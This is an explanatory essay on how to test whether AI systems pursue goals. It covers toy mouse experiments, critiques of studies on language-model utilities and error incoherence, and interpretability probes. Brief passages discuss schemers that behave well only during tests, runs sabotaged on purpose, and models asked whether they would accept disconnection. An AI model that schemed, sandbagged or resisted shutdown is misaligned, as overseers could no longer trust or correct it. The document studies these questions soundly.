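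Suppose our mouse reliably goes to the cheese in the open grid. One explanation is that it wants cheese. Another is that it steps towards the stronger smell, whatever happens next. Both predict the same moves in the open grid, so more trials there won't distinguish them. To make their predictions differ, we could put glass between the mouse and the cheese, low enough for the smell to drift over, so that the only way round begins with a step away from the smell. Once the mouse has had time to learn the layout, it should take that step if it wants cheese, and walk into the glass if it just follows the smell.

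If the mouse goes round, a defender of habits can amend the rule to "step towards the smell, or away from it if there is glass", which fits perfectly. But the amended rule also allows more policies, and we can count them as we did with the four earlier. The cheese can be on either side, with or without glass, which makes four situations and 16 deterministic policies. A utility function over the cheese fits two of them: always take the route to the cheese, or always take the other one. The original smell rule also fits two, if we allow the mouse to follow or avoid the smell. The amended rule fits four, because the mouse can make that choice separately with and without glass. If the mouse goes round every time, Selten's measure is 1 − 2/16 = 0.875 for the cheese and 1 − 4/16 = 0.75 for the amended rule.

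The same count would penalise the other side for amendments. Suppose the mouse walks into the glass and someone proposes that it wants cheese in open rooms but dislikes it behind glass. Her explanation would also fit four policies, while the smell explanation fits two.

Counting the policies each model can fit is a better test of whether two models are equally flexible than counting their adjustable numbers, because one number may allow many different behaviours. A large environment has too many policies to count, so we have to sample random ones and see what share each model can fit. Held-out trials can then partly replace the full count. If we fit the amended rule only to the open grid, it makes no prediction about the glass, while the utility function does.

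A utility function may also fit better than its rivals only because it is the only one that uses the room's layout. Comparing it with the smell rule alone is fair only if we think the mouse could be using nothing but smell. If the mouse can see the whole room, we should also test rules that use sight, such as "take the route that worked last time" or "take any route that reaches the cheese". The second is a satisficer's rule, and we'd need routes of different lengths to distinguish it from maximisation.

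### A procedure and what it costs

To put these checks in order, suppose the claim is that a particular mouse maximises a utility function that depends only on whether it gets cheese.

1. **Fix the utility class and the target variables before looking at the behaviour.** We list the cheese as the only target and say that the mouse likes it. The cost is that we may have left out what the mouse really cares about, in which case a low score refutes only the claim we made. This step turns the weakest claim, that the mouse maximises some function of its whole history, into the stronger one about states of the world. None of the later steps can test the weakest claim.

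2. **Work out how random and rule-following policies would score.** Say we plan 20 trials, half with the cheese on each side, and require the mouse to get the cheese at least 15 times. A coin-tosser passes 2% of the time, and a mouse that always goes left gets the cheese exactly 10 times and fails. But a mouse that really does find the cheese four times in five also fails, about 20% of the time. With 100 trials and a pass mark of 65, both errors fall below 1%, so the cost is mainly more trials. We must also be able to run or simulate the other policies in the same environment. This step tells us whether the claim about states could have failed in practice, and a pass rules out only the policies we tried.

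3. **Fit on some situations and predict in changed ones.** We watch the mouse in the open grid and predict what it will do with the glass in place. This leaves fewer trials for fitting, and we need enough control over the environment to change it. A failure is also harder to interpret, because the mouse may want the cheese and not yet understand the glass. In return we can test part of the strongest claim, that the mouse has one stable utility function. To test whether it cares about distant outcomes, we'd have to change what happens after the task is over and see whether its behaviour changes.

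4. **Compare the utility function with an equally flexible model that doesn't maximise.** This is probably the most expensive step, because someone has to build a good rival and then find situations in which the two disagree. Sometimes there won't be any, as with the shopper who spends half her money on each fruit. It is also the only step that can provide evidence for maximisation in particular. If the rival is a satisficer, we can vary the odds of finding cheese and look for choices that break expected utility theory. If it is a set of rules, we can test whether the supposed goal is simple, since a simple goal should predict as well as the rules do while fitting fewer policies.

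5. **Report what would have counted against the claim.** The researcher writes this down before the trials and publishes it with the result. She thereby gives up Boland's defence. She may still add a variable after a low score, but then she has a new claim and has to test it on new trials.

The report might say that the claim about the mouse would have failed if the mouse had got the cheese in fewer than 65 of 100 open trials, or if the smell rule had predicted its moves around the glass at least as well as the utility function did.

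## Judge claims that language models have utilities or lack coherent goals

Two widely discussed studies seem to disagree about whether language models maximise anything. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) reports that the preferences of more capable models fit a utility function better. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) reports that the longer models reason and act, the less consistent their failures become. For both studies, we can ask what a system that doesn't maximise anything would have scored.

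### A utility for a kayak

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked most questions ten times with the outcomes in each order and averaged the results. The study covered 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, all from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2.

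They then fitted a random utility model, in which each outcome has a bell-shaped distribution of utilities with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

The function Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Suppose a kayak, a horse and a New York apartment have mean utilities of 0, 1 and 2, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula then predicts that the model will choose the horse over the kayak 84% of the time, the apartment over the horse equally often, and the apartment over the kayak 98% of the time. With the variances fixed, the first two percentages determine the third, so the model's actual choices can contradict the formula.

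The utilities fitted larger models better, predicting more of their choices between held-out pairs. Larger models also had more definite preferences. The researchers found circular preferences like the pizza buyer's in fewer than 1% of the triples they sampled from the largest models.

### Who else would pass?

Tossing a coin for each choice would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, so this test has plenty of power to detect random choice. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and someone who tossed a coin once for each pair would have about one chance in 2<sup>121,000</sup> of making choices consistent with any ranking at all. This procedure can therefore easily give a negative result, unlike MEG with a rich utility class. The procedure gives each outcome one utility, however the question presents it, so the fitted function can't simply record whatever the model did.

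Now imagine a program that stores one number for each outcome, representing how favourably people write about it, and always names the outcome with the higher number. It never goes round in circles, and a utility function predicts its held-out choices perfectly. It would get top marks even if it did nothing but answer such questions. (A program that repeated the majority's choice on each pair could produce cycles, because majorities sometimes do, but not often where most people agree.)

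Some of the results suggest that language models are partly like this program. Larger models had more similar utilities than smaller ones did, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. They also simulated a citizens' assembly by giving Llama 3.3 70B the profiles of imaginary Americans based on census data. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions before it was trained to do so. Some of this agreement may reflect what the two models have in common, though, since a Llama model was playing the citizens.

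Other results fit the program less well. The utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Few people would endorse either view, and Mazeika and colleagues say that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. So GPT-4o probably isn't just repeating what most people say they believe, but it could still be picking up cruder associations from its training text, such as how sympathetically people write about different countries.

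Someone could separate these explanations by asking people to rate the 500 outcomes, predicting the model's choices from those ratings, and measuring how much the fitted utilities improve on those predictions. Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utilities with random ones, which are much easier to outperform.

### Always picking A

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first. It took $10,000 over the car in either order, and took the car over $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the opposite bias, favouring "B" in close cases.

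Critics argued that such order effects undermined the reported preferences. Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix that always picking "A" indicates indifference when the question has no option for it. Averaging over both orders counts this pattern as a 50–50 preference, and they found that averaging made the utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

The car example supports them, because the habit no longer decides the choice once the difference in value is large. But averaging would also improve the fit if models simply had a bias towards the first option, since the bias would help each outcome in one order and hurt it in the other. The improvement therefore isn't specific evidence of indifference.

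It also matters whether GPT-4o is indifferent or has a preferential gap, like Thornley's woman with the wedding album. We could test this by raising the offer to $3,300. If GPT-4o still picked "A", although it prefers $3,300 to $3,000, its preferences would be incomplete. The random utility model could still fit those choices. If $3,000 and $3,300 have mean utilities of 0 and 0.3 with standard deviations of 0.1, and the car has a mean of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 2, the formula predicts that GPT-4o takes the larger sum over the smaller 98% of the time, and either sum over the car about half the time. A preferential gap can therefore be fitted as a large variance for the car, so a good fit is no evidence against incomplete preferences.

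For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, several phrasings and labels, and misspelt prompts. They also barely changed when the questions followed long, irrelevant passages about software. This is evidence against the rankings being an accident of one prompt.

### From rankings to expected utility

A model can rank outcomes consistently without maximising expected utility, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The average gap was smaller for larger models, including when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, as with the outcome of a future election.

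This is a more demanding check than the ranking, but a small average gap can hide a clear violation. Suppose someone facing Allais's choices assigns utilities of 0 to nothing, 0.9 to a million dollars and 1 to five million, and adds 0.01 to anything she is certain to get. She values the certain million at 0.91 and the first gamble at 0.901, so she takes the million. In the second pair of choices, she values the chance of one million at 0.099 and the chance of five million at 0.1, so she takes the chance of five million. These choices violate expected utility theory, yet the gap would be below 0.01 for every one of her lotteries. Asking models Allais's questions directly would be a better test.

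The researchers also tested for means–end reasoning, using 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. They checked whether a model valued each starting point according to the endings it was likely to lead to. Larger models came closer to doing so. The fit was poor when they substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. This suggests that the utilities reflect how the world usually works, but a model that had only absorbed people's approval of hard work would give the same result. A model that values hard work as a means should rank it lower once it learns that the odds have changed.

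Finally, they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is some evidence that the rankings extend beyond questions with two options. But a model that associates the museum with its most famous painting would name that painting in both formats. In both, the model is also only describing what it would do.

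One experiment came closer to an intervention. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the simulated assembly, which raised its agreement on test questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its open answers matched its top choices 36.6% of the time before training and its new top choices 30.0% of the time afterwards. If the utilities guide the open answers, those answers should have changed too. We can't tell from the two percentages whether they did, because the old and new rankings overlap, so unchanged answers would still have matched some of the new top choices.

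### Whose preferences are they?

Mazeika and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. The weights were the same each time, and only the instruction about whom to play changed.

An actor playing Hamlet can give coherent answers without wanting to avenge anyone. We can include the role in the utility function, as MacDermott and colleagues would include an instruction among the target variables, but then we are no longer claiming that the model has one set of values. The ordinary assistant's utilities may also belong to a role, though perhaps one that training has made unusually stable.

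The results on delayed rewards also cast doubt on the claim that a model has one stable utility function. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums later, and left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent pattern. Larger models came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose a reward *t* months away is worth its amount divided by 1 + 0.1*t*. Then $1,500 in six months is worth about $938, so the model takes $1,000 now. If both payments are moved a year further away, the $1,500 is worth about $536 and the $1,000 about $455, so the model prefers to wait for the larger one. Once the year has passed, it will switch to the $1,000 without having learned anything new. Such a reversal would count against the strongest maximisation claim, but it is only a prediction from the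 curve, because the study always offered an immediate payment as the alternative.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues start from failures instead of preferences. If a model pursues the wrong goal, they reason, it should go wrong in the same way each time, whereas a "hot mess" will go wrong in different ways. They therefore give a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

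$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, all released by mid-2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times.

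Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or, in the software tasks, with the number of actions. Harder questions call for longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average as the shorter ones, but considerably less consistent.

It doesn't follow that long reasoning makes models inconsistent. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Raising the budget is an intervention, so it tests causation more directly than sorting attempts by length does. A long attempt may be a sign that the model is struggling or that the question has several plausible answers.

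Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but no more consistent, and perhaps less, on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of up to five million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They take this to mean that the networks learn the right objective before they can pursue it reliably.

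They conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably be inconsistent and won't come from pursuing a stable goal. Future accidents might then look more like industrial accidents than the work of a determined opponent.

### Can a purposeful system be inconsistent?

The measure is less informative about rare failures than it looks. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly except for a fraction *e* of its attempts, when it always gives the same wrong answer. Under the Brier score, one of the measures of error that Hägele and colleagues use, its total error is 2*e* and its squared bias is 2*e*², so

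$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{2e - 2e^2}{2e} = 1 - e$$

If the model makes the same error one time in ten, it scores 0.90. If it spread the same number of errors evenly over three wrong answers, it would score 0.93. A model that sabotaged one run in a hundred, in the same way each time, would score 0.99. So a high score means that repeating a task often gives a different result, but the failures may still have something in common.

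In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM makes the related complaint that a dangerous model could have a tiny bias and a somewhat larger variance without pursuing a bad goal any less coherently. He also points out that a broken model that always gives the same output counts as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers replied in the comments that a model with mostly variable errors would still be safer, because any unwanted goal would be less likely to persist across copies and over time. He accepted the point about the broken model.

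Variation can also be the best strategy. A commenter mentions games in which the best players randomise, as one should in rock-paper-scissors. This limits how far we can extend the measure to negotiation or conflict, where opponents can exploit predictable behaviour, but it doesn't explain wrong answers in a science test, where guessing at random never beats giving the most probable answer.

Most of the tasks also gave models no reason to fail on purpose. A model that secretly wanted power would gain nothing from a particular wrong answer about chemistry, so its mistakes there would come from ignorance or confusion. Error-incoherence isn't adjusted for what a model can do, although Everitt and colleagues tried to adjust their scores this way. RobertM similarly distinguishes bias caused by a lack of ability from bias caused by a different propensity, and he objects that the study leaves out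 deceptive schemers. The researcher replied that a schemer consistently brings about an outcome we don't want, so its failures would show up as bias. That is true once the schemer acts on its plan, but if it behaves well during tests, it will make only ordinary mistakes in them.

The questions about disconnection are more relevant, because a goal such as survival should favour one answer. Hägele and colleagues picked out a question on which Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers almost every time, as an example of especially high variance. Mazeika and colleagues might interpret the same behaviour as indifference, since they say a model can also express indifference by alternating at random. A maximiser can alternate between outcomes it values equally. The two studies also treat variation differently. If a model picks the better of two outcomes 70% of the time, the random utility model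 can fit those choices perfectly, but Hägele and colleagues would give them an error-incoherence of 0.7. Larger models could therefore do well on the first measure without doing well on the second.

Another commenter thinks the main finding is trivial. Models make more mistakes on harder tasks, and there is no reason to expect misaligned goals to have more influence on those tasks, so the share of error due to mistakes has to rise. The comparison of short and long attempts at the same question addresses part of this objection, but it doesn't rule out that the long attempts are the confused ones. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another forum post, argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

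The best argument for the study's relevance seems to come from a reader who defends it. Many people who worry about AI expect a system's abilities to generalise better than its intended goal does. Such a system would be able to achieve the goal it has, so it should fail in a consistent direction. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against this expectation, though the same reader suggests calling them "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems.

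The researchers conceded part of the criticism. One said that "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and its abstract says that the effect of model size depends on the experiment.

### How far to change one's mind

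| Claim | *Utility Engineering* | *The Hot Mess of AI* |
|---|---|---|
| The system maximises some function of its whole history | No change | No change |
| It maximises a function of states of the world | Modest support for a consistent ranking in what models say, and little for maximisation in what they do | Slight evidence against reliable pursuit of the assigned goal on long tasks |
| It has a simple, stable function over far-reaching outcomes | Very slight support from stability across wordings, which the role-playing and discounting results offset | Slight evidence against a consistent unintended goal in the models tested |

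The first row can't change, because every policy fits the weakest claim. In the second row, the size of the change depends on which alternative the reader had in mind. A reader who thought that large language models answer such questions more or less at random should abandon that view, but one who thought they reproduce attitudes absorbed from text has learned much less, since that hypothesis also predicts a good fit. Satisficing remains possible too, because a satisficer may rank outcomes with perfect consistency and still stop looking at the first one that is good enough.

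Hägele and colleagues' results should slightly lower our confidence that a model like Sonnet 4 has a settled goal, such as avoiding disconnection. The results don't cover goals that developers reward by mistake. The researchers say their tasks involved little of this, and they expect bias from badly specified rewards to dominate as models become more capable. A model trained on such rewards could pursue the wrong objective very consistently.

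Neither study includes a model released in the second half of 2026, so applying the findings to current systems means assuming that the trends have continued. The trend in *Utility Engineering* holds across many models, but it concerns answers to short questions. The trend in *The Hot Mess of AI* is clear for length of reasoning but much less clear for model size. A more direct test would give an agent long tasks in which its actions actually bring about some of the 500 outcomes, and check whether its stated ranking predicts which ones it works towards when its instructions leave the choice open.

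## Look for goals inside the system as an independent check

The measures so far all infer goals from what a system does or says. With a neural network, researchers can also examine the computation that produces this behaviour. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The activations change with the input, while the weights that produce them stay fixed after training. Researchers usually find out what activations encode by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from them, such as where the cheese is.

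If a probe could detect goals, we could compare its results with those of behavioural measures, as Regnault compared thermometers. But somebody has to label the probe's training examples, and the labels may depend on the same theory as the behavioural measures.

### Labels that assume the answer

Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera train a classifier of this kind in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They start from a definition based on behaviour. Suppose a mouse lives on two squares, and on each it can stay or cross to the other. It has four deterministic policies. If we pick one at random, each has a probability of 1/4. If we instead give each square a random reward and pick the best policy for those rewards, the mouse goes to the better square and stays there. The two policies that do this, one for each square, have a probability of 1/2 each. The other two, always staying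 and always crossing, have a probability of 0.

Xu and Rivera define goal-directedness as the ratio of the second probability to the first. It is 2 for a mouse that settles on one square and 0 for the other two policies. A large environment has too many policies to list, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of both kinds of policy. If the classifier gives a policy a probability *p* of having come from a reward, the ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*). For the mouse that settles on one square, *p* is 2/3, which gives the same ratio of 2.

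Xu and Rivera also compare dense rewards, which every state has, with sparse ones, which only a few states have. A mouse that gets a crumb for each correct step can do well by looking one step ahead, but one that gets nothing until the cheese at the end has to look further. They therefore expect sparse rewards to produce more far-sighted, goal-directed policies. In small artificial environments, where they could calculate the best policies exactly, their classifiers were not good enough to separate the two kinds of policy.

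For language models, they used training signals they considered analogous. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 on maths problems. The "dense" version learned from its errors on every token (a word or part of a word), and the "sparse" version learned from its error on one random token in each text. They then trained a classifier to tell the two apart by their activations and tested it on models trained on a different set of problems. It rated the one-token models sparsest, followed by models trained on ten tokens per text, then the dense models.

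The classifier detected something that carried over to new data. But it measures goal-directedness only if one-token training makes a model more goal-directed, and the labels depend on that assumption. The assumption seems weaker for language models than for mice. The error on a random token is, on average, the same as the average error over all tokens. Both versions therefore learned to predict the next token, and neither had to plan for a distant reward. One learned from a noisier signal, and the classifier may have detected the effects of that noise.

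Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is risky to assume a certain kind of training produces goal-directedness, since that is the hypothesis they want to test. One of their checks also failed. They took policies that had learned to deliver passengers in a simulated taxi game and changed 70 to 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers, which in this case took policies as input rather than activations, rated the altered policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera suspect that the classifiers were measuring how often the taxi stayed put.

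### Reading a map from the activations

Arghal and colleagues trained their probes to predict facts about the grid, which anyone can check, without labelling anything as goal-directed. They recorded GPT-OSS-20B's activations just before it started reasoning about a move and again just before it gave its answer. A probe used these activations and a square's coordinates to predict whether the square contained the model, the goal, a wall or nothing.

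The better type of probe classified roughly 70% of squares correctly. Its best estimates of the model's and the goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but it was poor at finding walls. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, did much worse. The better probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model reasoned.

The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Its best result for the first five moves together was 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But guessing is a weak baseline here too, because an agent in a corridor often repeats its last move. A decoder that could read only the next move and assumed the rest would be the same would also beat guessing.

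Finding the goal square's location in the model's activations doesn't show that reaching the square is the model's goal, since a model that avoided the square would need the same information.

### A wrong belief or a missing goal?

Probes may be more useful for explaining mistakes. A mouse that turns away from the cheese may not want it or may be wrong about where the cheese is. If we could use a probe to find where the mouse thinks the cheese is, we could check whether the move made sense given that belief.

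Arghal and colleagues did this with the decoded maps by checking how many of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map decoded at that moment. The average was 57.9%, ranging from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% on grids with few walls. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

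However, the decoded maps predicted the model's moves less well than the real grid did. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the real grid. At least 60% of the moves that were not optimal on the decoded map were optimal on the real grid, so the model often had better information than the probe recovered. The researchers got higher figures by allowing up to ten candidate positions for the model and the goal. But every extra candidate makes more moves count as optimal, just as extra target variables can only raise a MEG score.

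Missing walls also make the agent's mistakes harder to interpret. If the probe overlooks walls, the decoded map will be more open than the real grid, and the best route on it will often head straight for the goal. A walker that always steps towards the goal without planning would then make moves that are wrong on the real grid but look correct on the decoded map, even if it saw every wall. So a mistake that matches the decoded map could come from a false belief or from poor planning.

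The probes also rely on Dennett's assumption that a system's beliefs are mostly true. They are trained on the real grid, so they map each activation to whatever is usually true when it occurs. A probe can reveal an occasional false belief, but it would misidentify the beliefs of a system that was always wrong in the same way.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* by calculating how much worse a move is than the best move available given the system's beliefs. Suppose a mouse thinks there is a 70% chance that the cheese is on the left, and the cheese is worth 1 to it. Going left has an expected value of 0.7 and going right 0.3. If it goes right, the gap is 0.4. If it goes left and finds nothing, the gap is 0, and we can attribute the failure to its information.

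They applied this to 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B on a grid with a key and a locked door. The average gap was 0.47 when they made the model answer immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first, even though the probes located the model less accurately after reasoning. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway, so bad information can't explain those moves.

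To calculate the gap, though, we also need to know what the model values. Okcu and colleagues inferred this by fitting a value function to its moves, using the same exponential formula as MEG. The values depend on activations, but the researchers chose them for how well they predicted behaviour, so the method still assumes that the model more or less maximises something. The function also fit poorly, predicting 29% of new moves made without reasoning and 45% of those made after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. A large gap could therefore mean that the model failed to act on its preferences, or that the fitted preferences were wrong.

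### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a network's weights alone reveal what it has learned to do. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the points came from different distributions. Linear and non-linear classifiers given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each network had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't directly encode goals.

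But a network's weights, together with its layout, determine how it sorts points. We could rebuild each network from its weights, give it points from both tasks and see which ones it sorts correctly. That would show which task the network had learned, unless the same answers work for both, in which case there was no difference to find. So the experiment shows only that these classifiers couldn't extract the information from a list of raw weights.

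One likely reason is that the units within a hidden layer have no natural order. If a layer has ten units, we can renumber them in about 3.6 million ways without changing what the network does, and nearly every renumbering produces a different list of weights. Activations from a single network don't have this problem, because each unit has the same role every time. Arghal and colleagues took all their activations from one network, and Xu and Rivera's models all started from the same version of Llama. The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt that a probe trained on one network would work on an unrelated one, but it isn't evidence against either study.

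Sorting points is also barely a goal, because the network doesn't choose between actions that lead to different outcomes. We would have learned little about detecting agents even from a perfect result.

### Can one goal have many mechanisms?

Rajcic and Søgaard explain their result by multiple realisability, the idea that different mechanisms can implement the same goal. Two mice may both want cheese even if different mechanisms in their brains make them search for it, and one mouse may use several mechanisms. This is a good argument against a universal goal detector, but we can still study one system at a time. For example, a programmer can find the part of a chess program that evaluates positions, then do the same for another program that shares no code with the first.

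A more worrying problem is that one mechanism can fit several descriptions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation of certain kinds. They found two different algorithms that each passed a strict causal test. Whenever they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm and made the corresponding change to the network's activations, the algorithm and the network still gave the same output. Similarly, one description of a mouse's brain might contain a goal and another only rules, and both might pass every test of this kind.

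Méloux and colleagues suggest that we could settle for explanations that let us predict or control a system. For goals, this would be enough to choose between rival descriptions if they predicted different behaviour in some new situation, like the cheese behind glass. If their predictions never differed, we wouldn't need to choose between them to predict what the system will do.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may depend partly on the environment. Suppose a mouse has learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow. Its brain may represent nothing more specific than yellow things, so we couldn't discover from its brain alone that it is looking for cheese. That seems right, but we can examine its surroundings too. And "it looks for yellow things" is the better description for predicting what the mouse will do when it meets a yellow sponge.

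Their neuroscience example is harder to answer. They cite a study of mice whose brains tracked their progress through a task, and conclude that the mice didn't need to represent the goal itself. If they're right, a system can pursue a goal without containing a recognisable representation of it, so failing to find one isn't good evidence that the system has no goal.

### What a maximiser would look like inside

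Suppose we examine the brain of the mouse with three chambers and find a number for each chamber, along with a process that imagines routes and compares the numbers of the chambers they lead to. When we raise the number for chamber C, the mouse goes to C, and when we block its route, it finds another. This would be much better evidence of a goal than any fitted utility function. The detour matters because a mouse that only stored routes would also change course if we overwrote one, but it wouldn't know what to do when we blocked the new route.

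Scores inside a system count as an objective only if they are scores for outcomes. A language model gives every possible next token a score and is more likely to choose tokens with higher scores, and editing the scores changes its output. If scores for actions, such as choosing a token, counted as an objective, every language model would pass the test, just as every policy maximises some utility function over its own actions.

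The closest match to the mouse with numbered chambers is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decoded plans from a Sokoban-playing agent and found far fewer mistakes in its plans for the boxes than for its own movements. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism. Their network has groups of activations, which they call path channels, that represent the planned direction for pushing a box from each square. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

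The researchers then edited the activations to make the network choose a different move. This worked about 99% of the time when they edited the channels for the next action, but that is close to editing the output. Editing the planned paths of the boxes worked 86% of the time, which is better evidence that the plans guide what the network does.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a learned optimiser with its own value function. The network represents targets and compares paths to them, but the edits the researchers scored changed its plans and moves rather than its targets. To test whether the targets work as a goal, we could edit the activations that represent a target's location and see whether the network pushes boxes to the new location, even when that requires a detour.

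Their analysis also raises a doubt about whether the network maximises. Each step in training reduced its reward by 0.1, so the best solution is usually the shortest, but the path activations don't take length into account. The network tends to choose shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. In this respect it resembles a satisficer that takes the first path it finds, although its solutions usually look like a maximiser's. Examining the internals revealed a difference that would be hard to see in behaviour. But nothing in Sokoban happens by chance, so the analysis can't show whether the network weighs outcomes by their probabilities, as an expected-utility maximiser must.

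The evidence from language models is much weaker. Okcu and colleagues found that they could often change GPT-OSS-20B's preferred move by adding a sentence to its reasoning. When they adjusted its activations in a direction associated with a particular move, it chose that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than when they used a random direction. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations at a single layer with those from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else, and the move never changed in 456 attempts. Replacing activations at every layer changed the move, but that comes close to showing the model a different grid or overwriting its answer.

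These failures don't show that the model has no goal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers may be unable to control a behaviour reliably even after confirming that a mechanism helps cause it. Still, no single study here finds an objective in a language model, shows the model comparing outcomes against it, and redirects the model by editing it. Taufeeque and colleagues say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal. In the grid experiments the prompt supplied the goal, so even a successful edit might only have changed how the model understood its instructions. A better test would look for an objective that the prompt doesn't mention, edit it, and check whether the model's choices change to match across several unrelated tasks.
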